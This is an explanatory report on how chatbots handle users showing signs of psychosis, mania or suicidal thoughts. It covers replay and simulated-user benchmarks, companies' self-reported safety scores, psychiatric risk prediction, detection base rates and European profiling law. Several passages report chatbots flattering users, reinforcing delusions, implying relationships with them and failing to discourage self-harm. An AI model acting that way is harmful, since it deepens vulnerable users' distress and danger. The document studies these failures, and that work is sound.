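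A longer history could have this effect because it contains more bad replies to imitate, which would fit with what Mehta and colleagues found. Moore and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of length while holding constant how often the earlier chatbot messages had shown the same behaviour. Each additional 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and the rate of replies suggesting a relationship with the user by about 6, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4. Sycophancy did not clearly change. So length seems to matter in itself, at least for this model. However, only stretches from late in a conversation have 350 messages before them, and conversations that long may be harder to handle for other reasons.

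This is discouraging for the bereaved man who talks to the assistant every night. The assistant probably responds best to a single alarming message in a new conversation. If the product lets one conversation run for weeks, his message is more likely to come after a long shared history, when the assistant may respond less well.

### The app and the programming interface

Like most such tests, DelusionEval sends text directly to models through a programming interface (API). The public uses an app or website, where the company can add instructions, filters and memory. Kirgis and colleagues checked whether models behave the same way in both settings. Their research assistants pasted messages from a simulated user, played by the model Kimi K2, into the ChatGPT website and copied the answers back. The team also ran conversations through the API, using the same 14 opening prompts. Testing two versions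 of ChatGPT both ways produced 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Two people graded these for good behaviours, such as pushing back, and bad ones, such as reinforcing a delusion.

The API version of GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour as the website version, and the website version referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. For GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the website version did somewhat worse than the API. Testing only the API would therefore exaggerate how much GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o. The improvement was still real, because even on the website GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5.

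On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and then less and less, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. GPT-5's pattern is better for a user who is getting worse, but GPT-5 was still sycophantic nearly once per turn.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their GPT-5 results through the API, from early October 2025, with another researcher's results on the same prompts from mid-August. The model showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August, and roughly the reverse in October, although its name in the API was the same. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, and this update may explain the change. A test result from August would have been badly out of date within two months.

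### The companies' own scores

When OpenAI announced that update, it reported that the new version complied with the company's guidelines 92% of the time on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, compared with 27% for the August version. It also reported that clinicians found the new version gave 39% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, 42% fewer where users were emotionally reliant on ChatGPT, and 52% fewer where they talked about suicide or self-harm.

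Going by the automated scores, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. That is hard to reconcile with the 39% reduction the clinicians found, especially since they compared the new version with GPT-4o, an older and supposedly worse model. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had reported that GPT-5, as launched in August, gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies.

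Two features of the automated test may explain the gap. OpenAI built it around conversations that its existing models handled badly, so those models were bound to score poorly. The company also used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its performance. Clinicians' own judgement is less uniform, and any two of them agreed about a reply only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI's estimate for real conversations, a 65% reduction in poor replies, lies between the two figures.

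Since then OpenAI has published scores on mental health in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models:

| Published | Earlier version | Newer version | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 (August): 27% | GPT-5 (October): 92% | Fixed conversations |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 (October): 94.4% | GPT-5.1 Instant: 88.3% | Fixed conversations |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant (June): 99.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 98.1% | Simulated users, every reply scored |

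OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the fixed conversations as typically very long and seeded with bad replies from past models, which makes them harder than they sound. They therefore test something close to what Mehta and colleagues mean by recovery, and GPT-5.1 Instant was a little worse at it than the version it replaced. Early measurements on real users suggested, with low confidence, that GPT-5.1 Instant was slightly better.

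OpenAI added the simulated users before GPT-5.3 Instant, according to the system card for *GPT-5.4 Thinking*. They respond to what the model writes, and the score is the share of all the model's replies that break no policy. The fixed tests score only the final reply, so the rise from 92% to 98.1% does not measure progress. If a user were as difficult as the simulated ones, a failure rate of 1.9% per reply would mean about one bad reply in a 50-reply conversation.

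The same simulations produced a worse result on self-harm. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August system card, the score fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1%, so the failure rate tripled. OpenAI released the model anyway. It had seen no increase in poor replies when it tried the model on real users, and it promised to investigate the discrepancy. The following month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described the new model as on par with or better than GPT-5.6 Sol across all its safety evaluations, and reported significant gains on conversations where no single message reveals that the user may be planning self-harm or violence.

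OpenAI's high scores and DelusionEval's lower ones can both be right, because a reply can break no rule and still do nothing to discourage the user. In October 2025 OpenAI reported over 95% reliability in long conversations selected for their difficulty, and illustrated this with users asking for self-harm instructions. In DelusionEval, GPT-5.4, a later model, failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of its replies after a long history. In the standard DelusionEval test, it never facilitated self-harm and discouraged it 70% of the time. A perfect score for discouragement might not even be desirable, since the model would have to repeat its concern in every reply, even when the user has moved on to something else.

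### What replays and simulations can show

A replay holds the user constant, so when GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 answer the same message differently, the user's illness, sleep and character cannot explain the difference, as they could in a comparison of chat logs. Replays also use real people's messages, which are stranger than what most test authors would invent. In one replay, the user wrote only "Of course", and Gemini 3.1 Pro responded with a map of the "Great Weave" that supposedly held the multiverse together.

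The drawback of a replay is that the user can't react to the model being tested. Suppose the model tells the student that his theory is probably wrong and that he should sleep. His next message will still be the excited answer he gave to another chatbot's praise, so the test can't show whether he would have gone to bed, argued or closed the app. The replay may also put the model in a situation it would never have reached by itself, because its own first reply might have ended the matter.

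The choice of conversations also affects the scores. GPT-4o gave delusional replies 50.3% of the time when the researchers ran it on the DelusionEval histories, while the original chatbots, which were mostly GPT-4o, had done so 86.2% of the time. Some of that drop was expected, because the researchers had picked stretches where the original replies were bad, and a second attempt will usually be closer to average. The rest may be due to the original chatbots' instructions and memories, which are missing from the replay. If so, the test makes models look safer than they are in use.

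Simulated users do react to the chatbot, but their reactions are only another language model's prediction of how a troubled person would behave. In Kirgis and colleagues' audit, GPT-5 eventually persuaded its simulated user to call a crisis line. The user then kept typing from the ambulance and later from the hospital, and GPT-5 went along with it. A real person would probably have stopped typing in the ambulance, and a more alert chatbot might have questioned why the messages continued.

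Neither method measures changes in users' beliefs. Both rely on the reasonable guess that a chatbot which endorses fewer delusions will leave users less deluded. But Mehta and colleagues point out that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective, and their study left out the effect of corrections. A chatbot that bluntly told the student he was wrong would do well on most of DelusionEval's measures, but he might switch to another chatbot.

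## What psychiatry learned from screening for rare events

A company that wants its assistant to treat people in danger differently must first identify them. Psychiatrists have faced a similar problem for about fifty years in trying to predict which patients will die by suicide. Suicide is rare even in the highest-risk groups, and a missed case can end in death. Attempts to predict it have mostly failed. Asking patients directly about suicidal thoughts has worked better, provided someone then helps those who say yes.

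People often use "screening" for several different activities. A nurse who asks every emergency department patient about suicidal thoughts is looking for a current symptom. A program that reads a medical record and estimates a 3% chance of suicide within a year is predicting an event. A hospital that offers follow-up care only to patients who score above 3% is sorting people into risk classes, so any error in the score affects who gets help.

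### Bayes' rule in odds form

The strength of a positive test result depends on the positive likelihood ratio (LR+):

LR+ = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

This is how many times more often the test flags people who have the condition, or go on to the event, than people who don't. To use it, one first converts a probability into odds. A 20% chance, for example, is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Bayes' rule is then a single multiplication:

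odds after a positive result = odds before the test × LR+

About 2% of people die by suicide in the year after hospital treatment for self-harm, which is odds of 2 to 98, or 0.0204. If a test with a positive likelihood ratio (LR+) of 10 flags a patient from this group, that patient's odds rise tenfold to 0.204, which is a probability of 0.204 / 1.204, or 17%.

Spittal, Guo and colleagues did this calculation for several groups in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (2025). An LR+ of 10 is slightly better than the averages they found for real prediction models, and 50 is far better.

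| Event within a year | Base rate | Positive predictive value at LR+ 10 | At LR+ 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Suicide, after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% | 20% |
| Suicide, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% | 51% |
| Self-harm, after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% | 78% |
| Further self-harm, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% | 91% |

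With the same LR+ of 10, one flag in a thousand is correct in the top row and two in three are correct in the bottom row. The imaginary detector with 99% sensitivity and specificity has an LR+ of 99, but most of its flags for psychosis and mania were wrong.

Most decisions also concern a period shorter than a year. A doctor who is about to discharge a patient wants to know about the next few weeks. 6.5% of patients harm themselves within a year of leaving a psychiatric hospital, but only 2.1% do so within four weeks. For a test with an LR+ of 20, this lower rate reduces the positive predictive value from 58% to 30%.

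### How well algorithms predict suicide

Spittal and colleagues pooled 53 studies of machine learning models that search health records, insurance claims and national registers for combinations of factors that precede suicide or hospital treatment for self-harm. The studies covered 35 million records and 249,000 such events.

Average sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82%, and specificity from 91% to 95%, depending on the event and the type of study. The 82% comes from case-control studies, in which researchers select some people who harmed themselves and some who didn't, often in equal numbers. This design tends to exaggerate accuracy. In cohort studies, in which researchers track outcomes for a whole group of patients, the models identified only 45% of suicides and 46% of self-harm cases.

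To see what this means in practice, suppose a model with 45% sensitivity and 95% specificity assesses 10,000 people after hospital treatment for self-harm:

| | Die by suicide within a year | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 90 | 490 | 580 |
| Low risk | 110 | 9,310 | 9,420 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Most of the people in the high-risk group survive the year, and most of the deaths are in the low-risk group. The "low risk" label is also misleading because the risk is low only compared with that of the other patients. About 1.2% of the people who receive the label die within a year, more than a hundred times the rate in the general population.

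Papers on these models often report the area under the curve, a measure that makes the models look better. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who later has the event scores higher than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. The averages in the review ranged from 0.69 to 0.93, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This measure doesn't depend on how common the event is, so a model can do well on it even if nearly all its flags are wrong.

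Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate for finding people at risk or for deciding who gets treatment, and no better than the older questionnaires. They also checked the models against twelve standard criteria for a screening programme. The models clearly met one, because researchers know how common suicide and self-harm are, and partly met another, because there is some agreement about what to do after a positive result.

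The studies behind this verdict are weak. The reviewers judged only three of the 53 to be at low risk of bias. The low sensitivity also partly reflects the reviewers' choice of cut-off. Where a study offered several, they used the one that flagged the top 5% of scores. A lower cut-off would have missed fewer cases but raised more false alarms. In one large American study, the top 5% accounted for 48% of suicides over the next 90 days, almost ten times what random selection would have captured. The scores therefore did identify people at higher risk, even though only about 0.3% of those flagged died by suicide. Whether that information is useful depends on what a clinic does with it.

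### The English guidance against risk scores

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) published a clinical guideline on self-harm in 2022. It tells clinicians not to use risk tools, or the categories of low, medium and high risk, to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide whom to treat or discharge. In 2025, NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* applied the same approach to all mental health practitioners in England.

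NHS England reports that 17 people die by suicide in the UK every day and that five of them are in contact with mental health services. Clinicians had rated four of those five at low or no risk at their last contact. One parent describes an assessment of "three crude questions from a checklist" that rated their son at low risk the day before he died.

The four-in-five figure shows that risk ratings miss most deaths. NHS England takes it as evidence that the ratings don't work, but they could still contain some information. If clinicians had rated 95% of their patients as low risk, for instance, the other 5% would account for a fifth of the deaths, and each would be nearly five times as likely to die as a low-risk patient. Still, a service that gave less care to the low-risk group would be giving less care to most of the people who were going to die.

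A rating also goes out of date quickly. NHS England says suicidal impulses can change within minutes, and many people who act on them had no plan to do so shortly before. *New guidance for self-harm* (Mughal, Burton and colleagues, 2023), written by members of the NICE committee, adds that the ratings falsely reassure clinicians and lead services to exclude people rated low or medium risk. The committee had seen services withhold some treatments from anyone they didn't consider high risk.

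Both bodies want clinicians to assess what a person needs instead. NHS England gives the example of Jamil, who attempted suicide after his business failed. He is more likely to act on suicidal impulses when he has been drinking, has a migraine or feels he is a burden to others. His brother, exercise and hopes for a new business make him safer. Jamil and his clinician can use this to write a safety plan, which lists his warning signs, what helps him cope and the people he can contact. They don't need to estimate his chance of dying to do this, and they could not have learned about his migraines from a score of 17%. Similarly, the sleepless student needs to go to bed whether his score is high or low.

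### The critics' reply

In *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026) accept that hospitals shouldn't adopt untested models but argue that NICE's advice is far more definite than its evidence. NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) included only two studies, neither of which met the review's criteria. Both compared the ratings that different kinds of staff gave patients after self-harm, rather than care with and without a risk tool. The committee therefore relied mostly on its members' experience. It also decided not to recommend further research, because it thought new evidence would be unlikely to affect practice.

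Seyedsalehi and Fazel say NICE should have considered the many studies of how accurately models predict suicide. They also object that NHS England extended NICE's advice to a much wider group of patients without a new review of the evidence. They share the worry that services may use scores to deny care, but point out that services also deny care without scores, and that nobody has shown whether they do so more often with scores or without them.

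People on both sides have a stake in the argument. Seena Fazel helped develop several of the prediction tools. Nav Kapur, who sat on the NICE committee, is one of Spittal's co-authors, and his research underpins the NHS England guidance. Spittal and colleagues' results, published three years after the guideline, support NICE's claim that the tools predict poorly. They don't show whether using the tools makes services deny more care, so the critics are right on that point.

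Hart, Lignou and Fazel make a stronger case for scores in *Health Justice, Resource Allocation, and Age in Suicide Risk Assessment*. Mental health services cannot treat everyone, and assessing each patient's needs doesn't settle who goes first. In the year after a visit to an English emergency department for self-harm, the suicide rate is 1,874 per 100,000 among men aged 55 and over and 111 per 100,000 among women aged 15 to 24. Yet older people are less likely to be referred to a specialist. Hart and colleagues think a tool that takes age into account could correct for this more reliably than clinicians do.

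The fair comparison is therefore between a tool and a clinician's unaided judgement. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used* summarises a study in which most of the older questionnaires did no better than ratings by clinicians or by the patients themselves, and some did much worse. Newer models might do better, but they can reduce unfairness between old and young patients only if services act on their scores, and nobody has yet shown that doing so reduces deaths.

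According to Seyedsalehi and Fazel, the joint 2024 guideline from the US Department of Veterans Affairs and Department of Defense falls between these two positions. It treats screening with validated tools as an important part of routine care. It also says that the effect of prediction models on suicide rates is still unknown, warns that the models could worsen existing biases, and makes research on them a priority.

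### Using a model to prompt a question

A model can also be used to remind clinicians to talk to a patient, without deciding anyone's treatment. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) tested this in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's neurology clinics, which did not routinely ask every patient about suicide. When a patient checked in, a model estimated the chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days. At the 8% of visits where the estimate was 2% or more, the computer randomly either showed the clinician a pop-up alert or only placed a notice in the patient's file.

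Clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk at 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of visits with the notice. They documented an assessment at 22% of visits with the pop-up and 4% with the notice, compared with 8% for similar patients a year earlier. Reminders evidently work better when they interrupt people than when people have to notice them.

The trial was too small to show whether the alerts prevented suicide attempts, but it provided an unplanned check on the model. The model's estimates of 30-day risk averaged a little over 3%, which would mean about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. Walsh and colleagues found none in the records of either group. Either the model greatly overestimated the risk for neurology patients, or the records missed attempts, for instance because patients went to another hospital.

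A larger trial in three US health systems will measure suicide attempts. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* explains how a model might help even in clinics that already ask patients about suicidal thoughts. The usual process can end if a patient skips the questionnaire, refuses it or denies having such thoughts. A model that uses medical records could prompt the clinician to continue.

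### Asking everyone

Asking every patient about suicidal thoughts finds more people in danger. In *Assessment of Selective and Universal Screening for Suicide Risk*, DeVylder, Ryan and colleagues (2019) studied 15,003 children and teenagers in an emergency department and found that screening more than doubled the number staff identified as at risk of suicide.

Detection alone did not help in the Emergency Department Safety Assessment and Follow-up Evaluation (ED-SAFE), which NIMH's *Emergency departments could play significant role in reducing suicide attempts* calls the largest trial of its kind in the United States. The trial enrolled nearly 1,400 suicidal patients at eight hospitals. According to *Characteristics differentiating near-term multiple, distal multiple, and single suicide attempters*, the hospitals first gave their usual care, then began asking all patients about suicide, and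 finally added support for those at risk. The support included a further assessment by a doctor, a safety plan to fill in, and up to seven phone calls over the following year. Staff could also call a relative or friend up to four times.

With screening alone, staff identified more patients at risk, but the share who attempted suicide did not fall, according to SPRC's *Preventing Suicide in the Emergency Department*. When the hospitals added the support, the share who attempted suicide within a year was 5 percentage points lower than under usual care, AHRQ reports. That is one fewer person attempting suicide for about every 20 who received the support. Brown University (2017), whose researchers led the work, reports the drop as a 20% reduction in relative risk, with 30% fewer attempts in total. The phases ran one after another, so other changes over those years may have contributed.

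The calls took a lot of staff time. *Comparing the Acceptability and Quality of Intervention Modalities for Suicidality* says hospitals found the programme hard to sustain without research support. A second trial, ED-SAFE 2, helped eight emergency departments improve their routine care, emphasising safety plans that staff and patients wrote together. Suicides and suicide-related visits fell by 43%, according to *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk*. NIMH's *Emergency department intervention reduces adult suicide risk* adds that ordinary clinical staff could provide this care consistently.

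NHS England says that asking about suicide doesn't put the idea in someone's head, though many people worry that it will, and that talking openly often comes as a relief. Clumsy questions can still do harm. A checklist may seem impersonal, and a question like "You're not feeling suicidal, are you?" invites the patient to say no. People may also hide suicidal thoughts out of shame or fear of being sent to hospital.

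### How many false alarms a response can justify

ED-SAFE suggests judging a test together with the response that follows it. Let p be the chance that a flagged person needs the response, B the average benefit to someone who does, and C the cost to someone who doesn't. Responding does more good than harm if

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a question about sleep annoys a well person by 1 unit and benefits someone in the early stages of mania by an average of 500 units. The assistant should ask the question when the chance of mania is above 1/501, or about 0.2%. If the response is instead a forced hospital admission, which harms a well person by 250 units and brings the same benefit to an ill one, the chance would have to be above 250/750, or 33%. A test may therefore be accurate enough to justify asking about sleep even if it is far too inaccurate to justify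 forced admission.

But if the response does nothing, B is zero and no test is accurate enough to justify it, which may be why screening alone achieved so little in ED-SAFE. Other responses help so much and impose so little burden that even the base rate is above the threshold. Everyone should get those responses without a test.

Spittal and colleagues discuss a simulation that found a similar pattern for suicide prevention. A programme of contact and follow-up could be cost-effective if a test with 95% specificity identified at least 17% of the people who would go on to attempt suicide. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the threshold was 36%. The models in their cohort studies would pass both thresholds. Spittal and colleagues reply that a test with a sensitivity below 50% still denies treatment to most of the people who will need it. That is a good reason to offer a treatment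 to everyone if it is cheap enough, but a clinic with forty places and four hundred patients still has to choose whom to treat.

### Looking for psychosis before it begins

Psychiatrists also try to identify people who may be about to have a first episode of psychosis. Specialist clinics interview people who have sought help because of odd experiences, such as hearing a voice when nobody is there. The usefulness of these interviews depends heavily on who comes to the clinic.

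Suppose that 15% of the people who come to a clinic develop psychosis within three years, and that the interview has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%. Its LR+ is 1.9, so a positive result raises the chance of psychosis from 15% to 25%. A negative result lowers it to under 2%, which would reassure a worried family.

If interviewers asked the general population the same questions, they would flag about half of people. At a rate of 30 first episodes a year per 100,000 adults, about 0.09% of people would develop psychosis within three years, compared with 0.17% of those flagged. In this example, knowing that someone has sought help raises their estimated chance of psychosis more than 150 times, far more than a positive interview, which less than doubles it.

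An assistant's users include both people like those at the clinic and people like the general population. If people in the early stages of psychosis turn to chatbots for answers, as one of the Vanderbilt investigators suggested, then a user who asks whether strangers can hear their thoughts has more in common with the people at the clinic. A user who wants a spreadsheet formula isn't asking for help with her mental health, and an assistant that asked her about hearing voices would almost always waste her time.

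### Where the comparison with chatbots breaks down

A suicide prediction model has to forecast what someone will do over the coming months, often from old records. An assistant frequently has the easier task of recognising what a user has just written, such as that they want to die or that they haven't slept for four nights.

Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, studied Sona, a mental health chatbot. After each conversation, a language model checks the transcript for suicidal thoughts and alerts clinicians if it finds any. Among test conversations labelled by clinical experts, the model flagged all 58 in which someone was actively suicidal and only 2 of the 309 with no sign of a crisis. Its LR+ was about 155, compared with 10 or less for models that predict suicide. The test left out ambiguous conversations, so the figure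 would probably be lower in real use.

Reaching people was harder than detecting them with software. In the second phase of the study, 172 of 650 participants set off an alert, either in conversation or by reporting thoughts of death or self-harm on a questionnaire. Clinicians first tried to contact them after about 11 minutes on average, but never reached 99 of them (58%). In 71 completed assessments, clinicians found one person who was having suicidal thoughts then. That person had also set off an alert a month earlier but had not responded to calls, emails or texts. This time they answered a text, and a clinician arranged for someone to visit them.

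Of the 99 people the clinicians never reached, 55 kept talking to Sona. A chatbot can therefore respond to people who don't answer the phone, while they are still typing. However, the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether anything Sona wrote made them safer. The support that worked in ED-SAFE involved people phoning patients for a year, so designers should not expect the same results from an assistant that offers a few kind sentences and a helpline number.

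Recognising what users say also doesn't help with what they leave out. Someone ashamed of their suicidal thoughts may talk only about work. The student, if asked whether he was ill, would probably say he had never been better. Asking him when he last slept could get a more useful answer.

An assistant's replies can make a user's condition worse, whereas a blood test doesn't cause the disease it screens for. The assistant can stop telling the student that his theory is brilliant even if it doesn't know whether he is manic.

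## Can an assistant notice vulnerability without profiling?

To treat the sleepless student differently from the novelist, an assistant has to detect some difference between them. It might use a single message, or a file on each user that grows for years. More information usually reduces mistakes, but it also leaves a company holding more data about people's mental health, including that of the hundreds of millions who are well.

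### How often a flag would be right

Suppose a detector runs over 800 million weekly users, of whom 0.07% (560,000) show signs of psychosis or mania. It has a sensitivity of 90%, so it finds 504,000 of them. The number of false flags depends on its specificity:

| Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 504,000 | 7,994,400 | 5.9% |
| 99.9% | 504,000 | 799,440 | 38.7% |
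| 99.99% | 504,000 | 79,944 | 86.3% |

Each version misses the same 56,000 people, and finding them would barely improve the figures in the last column. Those figures depend almost entirely on how rarely a version flags people who are well.

Those figures are for users, but a detector checks individual messages, so each message a user sends is another chance for a false flag. Suppose the detector wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand, and a user who is well sends 50 messages a week. If the errors are independent, that user has a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.999^50) of being wrongly flagged at least once that week. If every well user wrote that much, the detector would wrongly flag about 39 million of them that week. A company could require several signs before it flags anyone, but it would then miss people who reveal little.

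Asking a plain question may help more than building a better detector. In the first row of the table, a flagged user has a 5.9% chance of being ill, or odds of about 0.063. Suppose the assistant asks how they have been sleeping, and 70% of the ill users but only 5% of the others answer that they have hardly slept. That answer multiplies the odds by 14 and raises the chance to 47%. The percentages are invented. Another advantage of asking is that the user supplies the fact knowingly.

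### What the 0.07% depends on

The base rate in this calculation comes from a detector too, and some of that detector's flags are false. OpenAI calls this a trade-off between precision (another name for positive predictive value) and recall (another name for sensitivity). A count of flags is therefore not a count of people. With 99% specificity, the imaginary detector would flag 1.06% of users, fifteen times the true share. Anyone who knows the error rates can correct for them:

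true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

OpenAI's announcement gives neither error rate and doesn't explain whether 0.07% is a corrected figure. If it is the raw share of users flagged, the true number could be very different:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.99% | 0.067% | 533,000 |
| 90% | 99.95% | 0.022% | 178,000 |
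| 90% | 99.93% | 0% | None |
| 50% | 99.99% | 0.12% | 960,000 |

If specificity drops by 0.06 percentage points, the estimate falls from half a million people to zero. Zero is implausible given how common psychosis is, but the table shows that the 0.07% figure is weak evidence on its own.

Human reviewers can't easily supply the missing error rates. They would have to determine whether a detector wrongly flags ten well users in a thousand (99% specificity) or one (99.9%), and reviewers who misjudged even five ordinary users in a thousand could not measure an error of one in a thousand. The 71% to 77% agreement among OpenAI's clinicians is not a direct guide to reviewers' accuracy, because the clinicians were judging whether replies in hard cases were desirable, not whether users were ill.

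### Whether recognising psychosis changes the reply

Noticing vulnerability is useful only if the assistant then behaves differently. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent fifteen models the same 30 messages, one a day, in November and December 2025. The messages came from a fictional man who is stressed, isolated and short of sleep. On day 2 he asks whether his phone is listening to him, because the ads match what he has said at home. By day 12 he wonders whether algorithms have shaped his co-workers' opinions. He gradually becomes psychotic, and his delusions come to include AI.

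Four psychology students rated each reply for clinical framing, the paper's term for treating the messages as signs of a possible mental health problem. The table shows seven of the models. A model's framing counts as stable from the first day it received the highest rating for at least three days in a row.

| Model | First clinical framing | Stable clinical framing | Days it advised a break from the chatbot |
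|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | Day 5 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | Day 10 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | Day 21 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Day 14 | Day 24 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | Day 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Day 26 | Never | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | Never | 0 |

Before models recognised the problem, they mostly answered his questions about surveillance as questions about technology. Afterwards they almost never did, and they gave him much more direct advice. But neither version of GPT-5.1 suggested that he step away from the chatbot, even after weeks of signs. Both tended to reassure him and present themselves as his helper, though the students did not agree well when they rated that kind of support. Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models never recognised the problem and became more supportive as he got worse.

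The model that reacted fastest may not have done best. By day 3 the man had mentioned stress, some well-matched ads and a bad night spent thinking about being watched through his devices. Plenty of healthy people could write that, and Sterna and colleagues call Claude Haiku's reaction premature. Every model talked to the same deteriorating man, so the study measures something like sensitivity but not specificity, and a model that told everyone to see a doctor on day 1 would have ranked first.

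### A running score of delusional language

A company could give the model an explicit signal instead of relying on it to notice vulnerability. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) built a small program that scores a message from 0 to 1 by how closely its language resembles posts in Reddit forums about paranoia, unreality and similar experiences. They had GPT-5-nano imitate users of those forums, based on five posts from each, and hold 34-turn conversations with three models.

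Without intervention, the simulated users' scores rose by about 0.02 a turn. When the researchers recomputed the score after each message and put it in the model's prompt, the scores fell by about 0.02 a turn, because the model stopped elaborating on strange ideas and moved towards neutral questions. The score came from the latest message alone, so the system didn't need to remember anything about the user.

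The study compared the model with one that received no score, so a standing instruction not to build on strange beliefs might have worked as well. It also measured success by the score itself, which would fall if the model merely changed the subject. The study did not involve any real person's beliefs.

On held-out test posts, the program had a precision of 94% and a recall of 88%. About half of the collected posts came from the forums, so those figures imply a specificity of about 94%. If 0.07% of users were ill, its precision would fall to about 1%. That may be tolerable for a signal that only makes the next reply more cautious, but it would be a poor basis for anything the user would mind. The labels are also doubtful. They record which forum a post came from, and when two people read 100 of the posts, their judgement matched the label for 80.

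Shimgekar and colleagues say such scores could count as "health-adjacent data". They want companies to ask for consent and explain what they infer, and they warn that advertisers could use the same scores to find people when they are most vulnerable.

### Five degrees of profiling

Profiling is automated processing of personal data to infer or predict something about a person, such as their health. An assistant could do very little of it or a great deal:

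| What the system uses | What it keeps for this purpose | What it might catch |
|---|---|---|
| The present message | Nothing | The student writes that he hasn't slept for four days |
| The whole conversation | Nothing once the conversation ends | The student's theory grows from a question into a discovery within an hour |
| Past conversations or memory | Old chats, or notes on them | The bereaved man stops mentioning other people |
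| A stored risk label | A score or category attached to the account | The woman with schizophrenia relapses and says little about it |
| Outside data, such as purchases or health records | The data, or a label based on them | An episode that a user never mentions at all |

Each step down the table could identify people whom the previous steps miss, but it also exposes more people to mistakes they cannot see. Storing a label is a bigger step than it looks because it replaces the evidence with a conclusion, whereas the assistant can read notes on a conversation alongside whatever the user writes next.

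A company can hold sensitive information about its users without building a system to profile them. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) found that all but one of the conversations it studied exposed at least one sensitive mental health attribute, and some revealed enough to reconstruct much of a profile. Exposure was about as common among users with little distress as among those with a lot. Because the logs already contain the material for a profile, a company that promises not to profile users is making a commitment about how it will use those logs.

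### What European law counts as profiling

Article 4 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health. The definition doesn't require storing the result, so a program that reads a single message from an identifiable user and estimates the chance that they are psychotic has profiled them, even if it immediately deletes the estimate. The running score above would probably count as profiling too.

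An assistant that tells anyone who mentions four sleepless nights to get some rest need not be profiling them, since it can respond to the statement about sleep without evaluating the person who made it. Lawyers could argue about whether a language model is profiling, because it doesn't usually produce a separate assessment of the user that anyone could inspect.

Health data get extra protection. Article 9 forbids companies to process them unless an exception applies, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held, in case C-184/20, that information which reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly is covered as well. An inference that somebody is manic is therefore hard to treat as ordinary data. Three of the exceptions might help:

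- **Explicit consent.** The woman with schizophrenia might agree to monitoring while she is well. The student has no reason to tick a box about psychosis, and by the time he has one, his consent may not be worth much.
- **Vital interests.** A company may process health data to protect someone's life if they are physically or legally incapable of consenting. A person who is typing long messages about the stock market will seldom meet that condition.
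- **Substantial public interest.** This needs a basis in EU or national law, so a company can't declare it for itself.

Article 22 also gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are narrower when the decision relies on health data. A gentler tone would hardly count as such an effect, but suspending an account or sending the police might.

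### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, a British charity that supports people in distress, launched a free Twitter tool called Radar on 29 October 2014. It emailed users whenever an account they followed posted a word or phrase from a list of worrying ones. The charity suspended it nine days later.

Radar scanned people's tweets without their consent and without notifying them. According to Samaritans, users with mental health problems objected that the tool invaded their privacy, that it would make them censor themselves in a place where they had found support, and that bullies could sign up for alerts as easily as friends could. BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* adds that people mocked the tool for its false alarms. Samaritans apologised, deleted the data and closed Radar for good in March 2015.

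Samaritans had argued that the tweets were public and that it wasn't legally responsible for the data. Britain's data protection regulator rejected both arguments in a letter that *ICO* (2015), a post on the blog Information Rights and Wrongs, reproduces in full. Radar singled people out to treat them differently, and it stored how many times each person had been flagged. An alert from Samaritans also changed what a tweet meant to whoever read it. The regulator cited media reports that only 4% of alerts were genuine and questioned whether a system with such a low success rate could be fair to the people it flagged. It concluded that Radar probably broke the law at the time.

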